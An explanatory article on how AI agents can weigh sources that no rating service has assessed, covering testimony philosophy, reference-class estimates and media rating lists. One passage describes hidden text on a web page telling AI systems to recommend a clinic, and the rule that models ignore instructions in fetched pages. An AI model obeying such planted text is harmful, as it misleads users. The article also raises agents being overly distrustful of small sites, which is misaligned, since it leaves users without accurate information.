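# How AI agents should judge the credibility of sources with no track record

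## When an AI agent meets a source nobody has rated

A source is the site, organisation, author or account behind a piece of information. Assessing a source means deciding how far to believe the information based on who is behind it. Historians, judges and journalists have long done this as part of their work, and language models have done it too since they began to search the web. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a web browser, and can take many steps before it answers.

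Companies and researchers rate news sites, and large outlets appear so often in training text that a model has some impression of them. Most sources have neither advantage. An unrated source is one that no rating organisation has assessed. An agent that finds one must choose whether to use the information, leave it out, look further, or pass it on with a warning.

### Where in a search the judging happens

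The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, describes the basic loop by which a model uses tools. The model writes a message addressed to a tool. A program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model writes a message that ends its turn.

To search the web, a model first sends a query and usually gets back a list of titles, addresses and short excerpts. It picks some addresses, calls another tool to fetch those pages, reads them, perhaps sends a new query, and finally writes an answer. Fetching documents for a model to use is called retrieval.

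An AI agent starts judging sources when it words its query, because the wording favours some publishers over others. A search for "side effects of" a supplement, for example, will bring up rather different sites from a search for "benefits of" it. The agent then chooses what to open from a title, an address and a line or two of text. A familiar name presumably has its largest advantage at this stage, because the agent has so little else to go on. Once it opens a page, the agent can consider details such as the author, the date, the links and the argument itself. It can also leave the page to find out who publishes it or whether anyone else reports the same thing. The agent makes its last judgment when it writes, by stating a claim flatly, attributing it, hedging it or dropping it.

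This arrangement makes the task harder in two ways. First, everything the agent fetches enters the same conversation as a tool result, whether it comes from a health ministry or an anonymous seller, so the model has to keep track of which sentence came from where. Second, the user sees only part of the process. OpenAI notes that users can see messages to and from tools only in some cases. Someone who receives an answer with three links can inspect those pages, but often won't know which others the agent passed over.

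### Credibility, reliability and truth

A source's reliability, its credibility, and the truth of the particular claim an agent is reading are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often what the source publishes on a given kind of subject turns out to be true. It is a fact about the source, whether or not anybody has measured it. Credibility is how far the source deserves to be believed on the evidence the reader has, so it can differ between readers.

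Suppose a user asks whether a footbridge outside a small town is open. The first result is a walking club's page with no named author and a design from about 2009. For years, 95% of the club's notices about local paths have been right, but nobody has counted, so the agent cannot know this. The page is therefore highly reliable but, on the evidence the agent has, only moderately credible. It lists the bridge as open, but a flood closed it last night. The second result is a travel site that launched last month and publishes unchecked text, about half of it wrong. It lists the bridge as closed, which happens to be true. An agent that follows the more reliable source would get the wrong answer without having reasoned badly.

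Even when a source has a rating, the rating only shifts the odds that a claim is true and cannot settle it. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, merged several lists of expert ratings into one score per domain (a site's registered web name, such as reuters.com). They concede that this treats everything on a site as equally good, which is rarely or never true. Low-scoring sites often reprint Associated Press articles, which are as accurate there as anywhere else.

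*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project to predict the credibility of web domains automatically, follows the communication researchers Berlo, Lemert and Mertz in dividing credibility into safety (trustworthiness), qualification (competence) and dynamism (how active the source is). The first two matter most for an agent, because a source can have one without the other. An honest amateur can be wrong about drug interactions, and a competent chemist can mislead readers to sell a product. Dynamism is a weaker guide to truth, because a site that publishes often may be either a newsroom or an automated program.

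### How much of the web has a rating

Rating is slow, and raters mostly score whole sites because, as Lin and colleagues point out, fact-checkers can check only a small fraction of what people post each day. Lin and colleagues' combined set of ratings covered 11,520 domains, the most of any such list in 2023. NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to score news publishers, now covers more than 35,000 sources in its *News Reliability Ratings*.

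These lists cover a tiny share of the web. Kondrup and colleagues built monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted 50.3 million domains in October 2024, 50.7 million in November and 45.0 million in December. Even using the December count, the smallest of the three, the research set covers only about one domain in 3,900. NewsGuard's list would cover about one in 1,300 if every entry were a web domain, but some are television channels, podcasts or social media accounts.

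The comparison is a bit unfair, since many of those millions are shops, company brochures and abandoned pages that no agent will ever need. But Lin and colleagues also checked their list against Open PageRank, which ranks domains by the links that point to them, and found 8,776 of their domains among its top 10 million. So even among the most linked-to sites, fewer than one in a thousand is in the set.

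NewsGuard, however, says the publishers it rates account for more than 95% of online engagement with news. The company is describing its own product, but the figure is plausible because online attention is very concentrated. An agent asked about yesterday's election may seldom open an unrated page, while one asked about a boiler part, a parish council or a rare disease will open one almost at once. Neither count measures the share of pages agents open that are unrated, which would be the more useful figure.

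Larger sets of labels exist, but the labels mean something else. Kondrup and colleagues assembled 662,575 domains marked credible or not credible. Almost all of them come from collections that separate legitimate sites from phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving up passwords, and only 4,818 come from lists about misinformation. Most of the labels therefore don't show whether a site's content is accurate.

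### What kinds of source these are

A new outlet has published too little for anyone to judge. Small local and specialist sites may have published for decades, but their audiences are too small to interest a rating company. These small sites probably contain much of the best information an agent will find, such as the only catalogue of a county's wells.

When the source is a private person or their account, the agent can learn almost nothing from the domain. Lin and colleagues dropped twelve domains from their analysis because they were not really news sites, including youtube.com, medium.com, wordpress.com and blogspot.com. Each of these hosts an enormous number of unconnected authors, so a single score for all of them would be meaningless. The agent has to treat the author as the source and find out who that is.

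A foreign-language source may be well known in its own country but unfamiliar to an agent trained mostly on English text. An imitation of a known outlet poses the opposite problem, because the agent recognises the name but the good record belongs to the real outlet. Machine-written sites are a third kind of unrated source. Kondrup and colleagues observe that text from language models is increasingly hard to tell from human writing, so fluent prose, which used to be weak evidence that someone had taken care, now tells the agent almost nothing.

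These groups overlap. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), for example, is an article on a specialist German site for IT professionals. According to a note at its foot, the text was edited or produced with AI assistance and then checked by an editor. It also has a named author and links to the primary document it discusses. An agent that dismissed it as machine-written would lose a usable account of a new set of rules.

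A source in any of these groups may have no track record, or it may have one that the agent does not know about. A track record consists of past claims that somebody has checked and can count as right or wrong. An outlet that opened last week has none. A forty-year-old local paper has an archive from which anyone could build a record, though perhaps nobody has. In other cases the record is complete, but the agent cannot access it. NewsGuard sells access to its scores and allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five of them as examples, so an agent without a subscription may treat a publisher as unknown even though a team of journalists has examined it in detail. NewsGuard also tracks publishers of false stories when they open new domains or move to new addresses, so a site with a new address may have a long record of publishing false stories.

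An agent that knows nothing about a site should first search for information about it. The agent has to estimate the site's reliability from indirect signs only if that search finds nothing.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agent misplaces trust when it relies on a source whose claim is false, and misplaces distrust when it sets aside a source whose claim is true. Both errors are defined by whether the claim turned out to be true, so an agent that judges sensibly will still make some of each.

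No fixed attitude toward unrated sources prevents both believing false claims and rejecting true ones. In an invented example, an agent meets 1,000 claims from unrated sites, and 700 of them are true. If it believes everything, it accepts 300 false claims, while refusing to use the sites avoids those errors but discards the 700 true claims. The agent can reduce one error without increasing the other only by telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

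Misplaced trust usually harms the user first. They may take the wrong dose or wire money to the wrong account. It can also harm people who never asked the agent anything. The errors OpenAI wants its models to avoid include incorrect medication dosages and inaccurate, damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify.

When an agent wrongly distrusts a source, the user gets no answer or a worse one from a better-known site, and the source loses readers. The people harmed most are probably those whose affairs only small sources cover. If residents of one valley document a contaminated well on a community page and no newspaper has reported it, an agent that skips unrated pages will tell the next family that it found no reports of a problem.

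People are also more likely to notice when an agent trusts a bad source than when it distrusts a good one. They can complain about a false sentence or put it in a headline, but users generally cannot see a page that the agent left out. Developers therefore probably hear far more about misplaced trust, which may tempt them to train agents that are too suspicious of small sites. Whether they do so would have to be tested.

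### What the developers' published rules cover

OpenAI's rules are most definite on the related question of whether an agent should follow instructions it finds on a web page. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* ranks instructions by who gave them and gives tool results no authority. The model should ignore any instruction in a fetched page unless someone with higher authority, such as the user, has told it to follow what the page contains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the current one, dated 29 October 2026, and found that the ranking is fundamentally unchanged and that manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category.

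A rule against following instructions found in sources doesn't help an agent judge whether a source's claims are true. An agent that follows the rule will ignore hidden text on a clinic's page that tells AI systems to recommend the clinic. But it can still repeat the page's false claim that the clinic has the lowest infection rate in the country, because that claim isn't an instruction.

The October 2026 version comes closer to addressing what an agent should believe in a new section on context, which includes earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick reports that the model should not use context "merely because it is available", and should weigh its usefulness against risks such as staleness, misreading and the wrong audience. The first two risks apply directly to a page from an unknown site, though the examples don't include plain falsehood. Where something is unclear or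 an action is expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. The Spec gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one with changed bank details. Checking is the easy choice here because it causes only a short delay if the new details are correct, whereas paying the wrong account would lose the whole sum.

Many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec may be too easy. Mowshowitz complains that their answers are overdetermined, so they teach little about difficult cases. For those, OpenAI relies mostly on the model's judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the new version, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. An earlier update, dated 18 August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*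 (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a user has already read a dubious page and bases a question on it.

Anthropic relies more openly on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, says a model can be guided by clear rules and decision procedures, or by cultivating good judgment and sound values that it applies in context. For Mowshowitz, the main contrast between the two companies is that OpenAI writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. The constitution also traces most foreseeable failures to harmful values, a lack of wisdom or limited knowledge, including limited knowledge of the world and of the context in which the model works. An agent that mistakes an imitation for the real newspaper fails through limited knowledge, however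 good its values are. Anthropic can add narrower guidelines on particular matters, such as tool integrations.

Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. But even a model that followed the documents exactly would still have much to work out about the walking club's page. The notice contains no hidden instruction or changed bank details, but the agent would still need some idea of how often pages like it are right.

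## Choosing a starting level of trust

An agent already treats the walking club's page in some way before checking anything about the club, even if it only keeps reading. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a person may believe on a stranger's word. They use the term "testimony" for anything people learn because someone else said or wrote it.

Almost everyone in the debate about testimony agrees that people can't do without it, but they disagree about when a reader may rely on it. Even David Hume, usually considered the doubter, wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*).

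### Believe, ask for reasons, or suspend judgment

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. He compared testimony with perception, which people rely on without first proving that their eyes work. He also thought people are disposed to tell the truth, to believe others and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. In 1992 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady added that it is hopeless to try to prove that people generally tell the truth before believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates this with someone who might check Alice's statements with Bill and Bill's with Carly, and would end up going in a circle or never finish.

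Reid's permission to trust a speaker ends once there is evidence against that speaker. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver may reasonably believe the speaker until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded.

Hume, and more recently Elizabeth Fricker, require positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and those reasons must not rest on more testimony. Fricker's strongest example is an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. A first-time reader knows nothing against the blogger, so Reid's rule lets the reader believe whatever the blogger writes, which seems gullible. Fricker also avoids Coady's objection, because she requires reasons to trust only this speaker, on this subject and occasion, rather than evidence that people in general tell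 the truth. The usual reply is that this is still too demanding. A traveller who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel seems justified in following the directions, despite knowing nothing about the passer-by, and a three-year-old seems justified in believing a parent.

Fricker's rule is even harder for a language model to follow than for a traveller. A model learned nearly everything it knows from text that other people wrote, so almost any reason it could give for trusting a site would itself rest on testimony. It can check some claims by calculating or running code, but it cannot walk to the footbridge and look. An agent that applied the rule strictly could believe very little, so in practice it has to accept reasons that come from other sources.

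The remaining option is to suspend judgment, which means believing neither the claim nor its denial. This accurately reflects the lack of evidence either way and keeps the question open. Hume's rule, properly applied, also supports suspending judgment, because a lack of reasons to believe a page is not evidence that the page is false. An agent that wrongly concludes the page is false may stop looking for evidence. The drawback of suspending judgment is that the user still has to choose a route to the station, and an agent with no opinion about the bridge leaves them to guess.

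Reid's rule seems safest where the speaker, like the passer-by, did not know the question was coming and gains nothing by lying, as with a library's page of opening hours. A page that ranks well for "best joint supplement" may exist only because its publisher wanted people with that question to find it, so the agent has reason to doubt the page before reading it. A general permission to believe does not help when sources disagree, as the walking club and the travel site did about the bridge. Goldman points out that a listener may be entitled to believe each of two speakers individually but cannot believe both. In that case, the agent needs evidence about the speakers.

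### Which evidence survives without a track record

Goldman asks how a novice, who has no usable opinions of their own in a field, can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including their formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of the five. An agent judging a new source has only the other four, which are all weaker evidence than they appear.

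An agent needs a source's arguments most when it knows little about the subject, but then it can't check much of what an expert says. Goldman suggests watching how experts respond to each other instead. If one answers every objection and the other never does, even a listener who can't follow the details has some evidence that the first knows more. But an agent reading a single page has no such exchange to judge. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may show only good coaching.

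Agreement counts only if the people who agree have some independence from each other. Suppose X asserts a claim and Y then asserts it too. Y's agreement should raise the agent's confidence by this factor:

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is false)

If Y copies everything from X, both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1, so Y adds no evidence. The same holds if Y repeats 80% of what X says whether or not it is true, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to repeat X's true claims than X's false ones. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

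Credentials can still help an agent judge a source with no track record. A new site may have an author with an established record, and a medical licence or degree gives its holder some of the credibility of the institution that granted it. Goldman explains that if novices can establish that certain people are experts, the people those experts train probably have similar knowledge. A hospital's new website similarly gets some credibility from the hospital. But many people who run small specialist sites are unknown and have no employer, training or colleagues from which to gain credibility.

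A source's interests are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to find, even when the source is new. An agent can check whether a site that opened this morning sells the product it describes. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap like that justifies lower confidence in a seller's account of its own product, though it doesn't show that anyone lied, since the companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study. Biases that a whole field shares are much harder to see from outside.

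An agent can sometimes build a track record for a source that lacks one by checking its old claims. Goldman gives the example of a prediction, made in 2000, of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Only a specialist can assess the prediction in advance, but anyone there on the day can see whether it was right. Similarly, if a site's archive includes forecasts, repair instructions or early reports of events that other sources later documented, the agent can count how many held up. Correct answers are stronger evidence when they are specific, because they are harder to guess. Someone who repeatedly names the one part in a catalogue of 5,000 that fixes a fault is unlikely to be guessing, whereas coin flips would match the right answer to about half of all yes-or-no questions.

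### When a new name costs nothing

An agent that is generous to newcomers until they do something wrong would find that policy hard to sustain, for reasons Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*. In communities where people can easily discard one name and take another, they can misbehave without damage to their reputation. Friedman and Resnick argue that such a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers have to "pay their dues", which means that established members treat them badly until they have earned a reputation of their own.

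Suppose an agent gives every new website a trust level of 0.6 and has lowered one dishonest site to 0.2. The owner can register a new address for a few pounds and return to 0.6. Unless the agent can recognise the owner, it can't keep anyone below the starting level for long. To penalise dishonesty, it then has to start every new site at a low level, including honest ones, because it can't yet tell them apart.

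When sources can easily change names, newcomers are also less reliable on average. Suppose 80 honest people and 20 liars each open a site in January. The honest sites are right 90% of the time and the liars' sites 30%, so the average new site is right 78% of the time. If each liar instead abandons their site every month and opens another, the year's new sites include 80 honest ones and 240 dishonest ones, and the average falls to 45%. An agent that measures new sites correctly will then believe them much less, even though the number of liars and the accuracy of the honest sites haven't changed.

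The seminar slides *Cheap Pseudonyms* describe dues-paying as inefficient and then consider payments for identifiers. If a name costs £500, an honest publisher pays once, while a liar who needs twelve names a year pays £6,000. An agent can't charge publishers a fee, but it can give weight to things that are hard to replace, such as a professional registration or an address that the same group has used for fifteen years. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, since a village history society that started last spring has neither.

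One agent's distrust of new sources will not deter anybody. But when millions of people search through the same few models, publishers plan around the models' defaults, and Friedman and Resnick's argument applies to the developers who set those defaults.

### Unknown and unreliable as separate grades

An agent that starts with low trust may confuse an untested source with one that has proved unreliable. The Admiralty code, a grading system that British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War and NATO still uses, separates the two. Each report gets a letter for its source and a digit for its information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). Analysts give E to a source with a poor track record and F to a source with no track record, which means that its reliability cannot be judged. The digits run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable),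 with 6 for information whose truth cannot be judged.

The two grades are supposed to be separate. A first report from an unknown informant can be F1 if other sources confirm it, and a trusted informant's report can be A5. In practice, analysts tend to give matching grades. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 1968 in which people mostly assigned pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. If the habit extends to the end of the scale, a newcomer's report will tend to get F6 even when the agent could have confirmed it.

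People who read the grades also have trouble with them. Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment that Samet published in 1975, in which US army captains compared pairs of graded reports and also assigned each grade a probability. In a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or left the order unclear. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked people for the same judgments twice. According to Kelly and colleagues, people's answers were less consistent when the letter and digit conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched. The samples were small, and Kelly and colleagues set out to repeat the work with 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people.

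Samet asked for probabilities only for the letters A to E. Kelly and colleagues used A, C and E for the graded reports, and F appeared only as a wrong option in a screening question. So neither experiment shows whether analysts treat an unknown source, graded F, as middling, slightly suspect or worse than a proven liar. The layout may well encourage the last reading, since F comes straight after E. An agent's designers could avoid the problem by recording "unknown" in a separate field.

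Google has written instructions for the same situation. About 16,000 contractors grade its search results, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google uses the grades in bulk to test its ranking systems and as training data, though a single grade can't move a page up or down. Google's current manual, *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), requires raters to research a site's reputation every time they grade a page's quality, and to favor what outsiders say about the site over what the site says about itself.

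A search for a source's reputation often finds nothing. Google says this is "not indicative of high or low quality" for small websites, because many local businesses and community organisations rely on word of mouth. It takes the same view of private people who post under an alias. In these cases, Google's raters should pay extra attention to everything else about the page, especially on subjects such as health and money, where errors do the most damage.

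Google expects large sites and professional authors to have some reputation, which makes its advice more useful than a rule that a missing reputation never matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders have written about 95% of real national banks but only 10% of fake ones. Fake banks are then 18 times as likely as real ones to have no outside coverage (90% against 5%), so an agent should trust a bank less if it finds none. If outsiders have written about 20% of real walking clubs and 10% of fake ones, a lack of coverage is nearly as common among real clubs (80%) as fake ones (90%), and the agent learns almost nothing from it. Google's manual doesn't give a starting level of trust.

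### Setting a number from a reference class

A reference class is a group of similar sources whose average reliability serves as a first estimate for a new source. To use it, an agent needs the average and a weight, which is the number of checked claims from the new source that should count as much as the average.

Statisticians represent the pair with a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over every possible reliability from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, which behave like counts of right and wrong claims. With an average of 0.7 and a weight of 4, the source starts with 2.8 imaginary right claims and 1.2 wrong ones. Each real claim that the agent checks adds 1 to the matching count, so the estimate becomes:

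(average × weight + claims right) ÷ (weight + claims checked)

If the agent checks eight of the source's claims and seven prove right, the formula gives (2.8 + 7) ÷ (4 + 8), or about 0.82. This is slightly lower than the raw score of 0.875 because the formula includes the class average. The class average has a larger effect when there is less evidence. After a single check that proves right, the raw score would be 1.0, while the formula gives 0.76.

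The weight should depend on how similar the members of the class are. In a Beta distribution, the variance is average × (1 − average) ÷ (weight + 1). For an average of 0.7, a weight of 4 means that members typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, and a weight of 20 means about 10. An agent that has only guessed the average should use a lower weight, because the guess adds uncertainty. Nobody has measured the average for most kinds of small website, so weights will usually be low.

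Storing an average and a weight also lets an agent distinguish the Admiralty code's E from its F. An E source, with a long bad record, might have an average of 0.2 and a weight of 50. An F source, which nobody has judged, might have an average of 0.5 and a weight of 2. If each then makes eight claims and seven are correct, the F source's average rises to 0.80, but the E source's rises only to 0.29. An agent should store both numbers because a single trust score would hide this difference.

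The formula estimates the source's reliability, but the probability of a particular claim also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The formula also treats all checked claims as equally informative, which they rarely are. A supplement seller may give its address, the chemical formula and the plant's history correctly, then lie about what the pills do. Accuracy on the easy claims shouldn't earn trust for the claim about the pills' effects. The agent should count claims of the kind it wants to rely on, though these are the hardest to check, as Goldman's novice finds.

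### How the choice of class changes the answer

Every source belongs to many classes. Suppose an agent looking for a boiler part finds a four-month-old site where a working heating engineer writes about boilers and sells spare parts. The agent could reasonably place it in any of the classes below. The averages and weights are invented, and the last column assumes seven of eight checked claims were right.

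| Reference class | Starting average | Weight | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites less than a year old | 0.40 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Trade and hobby sites with a named author | 0.70 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Shops describing goods they sell | 0.60 | 20 | 0.68 |
| Heating engineers writing about boilers | 0.90 | 10 | 0.89 |

Before any checks, the estimates range from 0.40 to 0.90 depending on the class chosen, so that choice matters more than anything else the agent knows. Eight checks narrow the range to 0.68–0.89. After 80 checks with 70 right, the estimates would differ by only about 0.06, but an agent buying a valve won't check that many claims.

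A narrow class is usually more relevant, but fewer of its members have been tested, so its average is less certain. The class should fit the claim as well as the site. Similarly, under Google's manual, a patient's account of coping with liver cancer treatment is acceptable, but life expectancies under each treatment should come from experts. An agent can therefore start with high trust in a patient's account of coping and low trust in the life expectancies on the same blog. On the heating engineer's site, a claim about which valve fits a model belongs in the engineers' class, and "ours is the best value" belongs in the shops' class.

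A class average can be correct and still be unfair to a good newcomer. In a class with an average of 0.7 and a weight of 4, nearly one source in five is right more than 90% of the time, and about as many are right less than half the time, yet all of them start at 0.7. A good source's score rises only as the agent checks its claims, and how fast it rises depends heavily on the class. A site that is right 95% of the time but starts at 0.4 needs about 11 checked claims to reach 0.8 if the weight is 4, and about 54 if the weight is 20.

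Some of this unfairness is unavoidable when an agent knows little about a source, but some comes from mistakes it can avoid. The agent may define the class by a feature that has little to do with accuracy, such as a plain design or a less common language. It may also take the class's average accuracy from claims that fact-checkers picked because they looked false, which makes the whole class appear less accurate than it is. Programs that estimate reliability from a site's measurable features can repeat both mistakes on a larger scale.

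The worst starting estimate is one so low that the agent never gathers the evidence to correct it. If an agent skips every site below 0.5, it will never check the claims of a good site that starts at 0.4, so its estimate will stay at 0.4. It also won't discover if its average for that class of sites is too low. The agent can avoid this by occasionally opening pages it would normally skip and checking a few of their claims, preferably when a mistake would do the user little harm.

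## Using media rating lists, and what a missing rating means

If somebody has already assessed a site, an agent can start from that assessment instead of picking a reference class and guessing its average. Several organisations publish ratings of whole outlets, and looking one up takes almost no time. But raters measure different things, and few researchers have tested whether a high score means a site's articles are true.

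### How raters score an outlet

NewsGuard scores news sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated on 14 April 2026, divides the points among nine criteria. The first five concern credibility and carry 75 points, and the other four concern transparency and carry 25.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
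| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

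NewsGuard gives a site either all of a criterion's points or none. If a criterion doesn't apply, as with advertising labels on a site without advertising, the site gets the points. A trained journalist examines the site, investigates who owns and finances it, and contacts the publisher about any criterion the site may fail. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the result. NewsGuard calls sites that score 60 to 74 "credible with exceptions" and tells readers to be cautious about anything lower. Satire sites, and platforms that mainly host users' unvetted posts, get a description but no score.

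The score combines accuracy with good conduct. A site that failed only the first criterion would still have 78 points. NewsGuard lists that failure as a possible reason to fail the second criterion too, which would leave exactly 60. If the site also left serious errors uncorrected, it would drop to 47.5. So a publisher of serious falsehoods can fall on either side of the line, depending on how many related criteria the analysts decide it fails.

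Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning, relies more on past errors. It uses fact-checks of each outlet's articles to place the outlet on one of six levels of factual accuracy, from very high to very low, according to *ReCOVery* (2020), a collection of labelled news about COVID-19. This comes close to a track record, although fact-checkers don't pick articles at random. The site scores bias separately. According to *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021), raters scored each outlet from 0 to 10, with 10 as the most biased, on wording and headlines, facts and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation, then averaged the four scores.

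Ad Fontes Media, an American company, has analysts read or watch a sample of an outlet's content. Panels with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning members score each item from 0 to 64 for reliability and from −42 (left) to 42 (right) for bias. Its ratings mostly cover the United States, according to the technical appendix to Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. Each entry gives a verdict, such as "generally reliable" or "no consensus", and links to the discussions, so an agent can read the reasons for it.

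Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, combines existing lists, including Wikipedia discussions in three languages, into scores from 0 to 1 for 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. It converts each list to the same scale and averages the ratings available for each domain. Some of the conversions are crude, such as giving a 1 to every university on a 2023 world ranking and a 0 to every site on one blacklist of hoax publishers. The average doesn't show how many raters it includes, so a score from one rater can look as reliable as one from ten.

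Science Feedback also raises or lowers a domain's score based on fact-checks of individual pages. Popular sites attract more checks, so it divides the result by the site's monthly visitors. One false page therefore counts 100 times as much on a site with 10,000 monthly visitors as on a site with a million, before conversion to the common scale. An agent should be wary of a small site's low score if a single page could account for it.

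### How far the raters agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, then combined them into a list of 11,520 domains. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of the domains, a set by Jana Lasser and colleagues covered 4,767, and Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 3,216. The Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites, supplied 1,388. Ad Fontes had rated 283, and a group of professional fact-checkers had rated 60. Some pairs of sets shared few domains. For example, NewsGuard and the fact-checkers had only 44 in common.

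The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. A correlation of 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other can predict, here about 10% to 74%. Lin and colleagues call this substantial agreement. Their combined score's weaker correlations were mostly due to the Iffy index, which has only two possible values.

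They then estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones and used principal component analysis to find the single scale that captured the most variation. That scale accounted for 68.21% of the variation. This figure slightly overstates the agreement between raters, because three of them supplied several scores for each site, such as reliability and lack of bias. The analysis therefore covered 16 sets of scores, and some of the overlap is between one rater's own scores. Even so, raters who followed their personal tastes would be unlikely to produce such a strong common scale.

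Some raters give much lower scores than others. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their domains below 0.60, while Ad Fontes scored 29% of its domains that low. Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of sites, since most of the fact-checkers' 60 were poor. But raters also disagree about the same site. Common Dreams, a left-leaning American news site, scored 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from Ad Fontes, 0.38 in Lasser's set and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Its combined score of 0.54 doesn't show that disagreement, so an agent should look at the separate ratings where it can.

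Agreement among raters means little when they copy one another, as some do. Iffy+, a list related to the Iffy index, takes many of its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Raters who work separately may still share assumptions. If they all reward a named editor and a corrections page, they will agree about a site that has both, even if its articles are often wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings cannot remove a bias that every rater shares.

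### Ratings against checked articles

A better test is to check articles from rated sites and see whether the ratings predicted the results. Two early studies did part of this, using sites that journalists and fact-checkers had flagged as sources of misinformation. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) sampled 50 articles, choosing a site at random each time so that the biggest publishers wouldn't dominate. Researchers could verify fewer than 15% of the articles that made a factual claim. *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* (2018) also sampled 50 articles, but favoured the sites that published most. Researchers verified 27%, partly because some of those sites copy many articles from other publishers. When they instead favoured the articles people shared most, the proportion they could verify fell by half.

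An article from a flagged site is therefore more likely than not to be false or impossible to verify. But the 27% is based on only 50 articles, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 40%. Neither study checked articles from well-rated sites the same way, so the studies don't show how well a rating separates good sites from bad ones.

*Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) allows a rough comparison of health articles from sources rated reliable and unreliable. The researchers used a program to match articles with claims that fact-checkers had judged, and to estimate whether each article supported the claim. This produced about 51,000 labels, of which 62% were "unknown". The labels were 20% "true" and 17% "false" for sources rated reliable, and 17% "true" and 22% "false" for sources rated unreliable.

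The odds of "true" against "false" were therefore only about 1.5 times as high for the reliable sources. That difference would move a claim from a 50% chance of being true to 60%. The real difference is probably larger, because the program's mistakes would hide some of it and fact-checkers seldom check claims that nobody doubts. But the researchers concluded that a source's credibility isn't enough to assess an article, and that somebody has to assess the claims the article makes.

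*Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) reports a more favourable result. Its researchers labelled tweets about COVID-19 vaccines by hand and found that source ratings matched the labels well overall. However, they took many of their true claims from the Associated Press and NPR, which they treated as reliable because of those outlets' standing, so the test partly assumed what it was meant to show.

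None of these researchers measured how often sites that score 90 are right compared with sites that score 70. An agent can use a large gap in scores to decide which of two sites to open first, but it shouldn't read a score of 0.86 as an 86% chance that an article is true. The evidence is best for very low ratings, which are a good reason to look for another source.

### Old scores and uncovered countries

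A score that an agent stored years ago can still be useful, at least for NewsGuard. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined changes in the database since 2019 and found that its ratings and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, especially for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. The team's conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), give an average of about two years between changes to a score.

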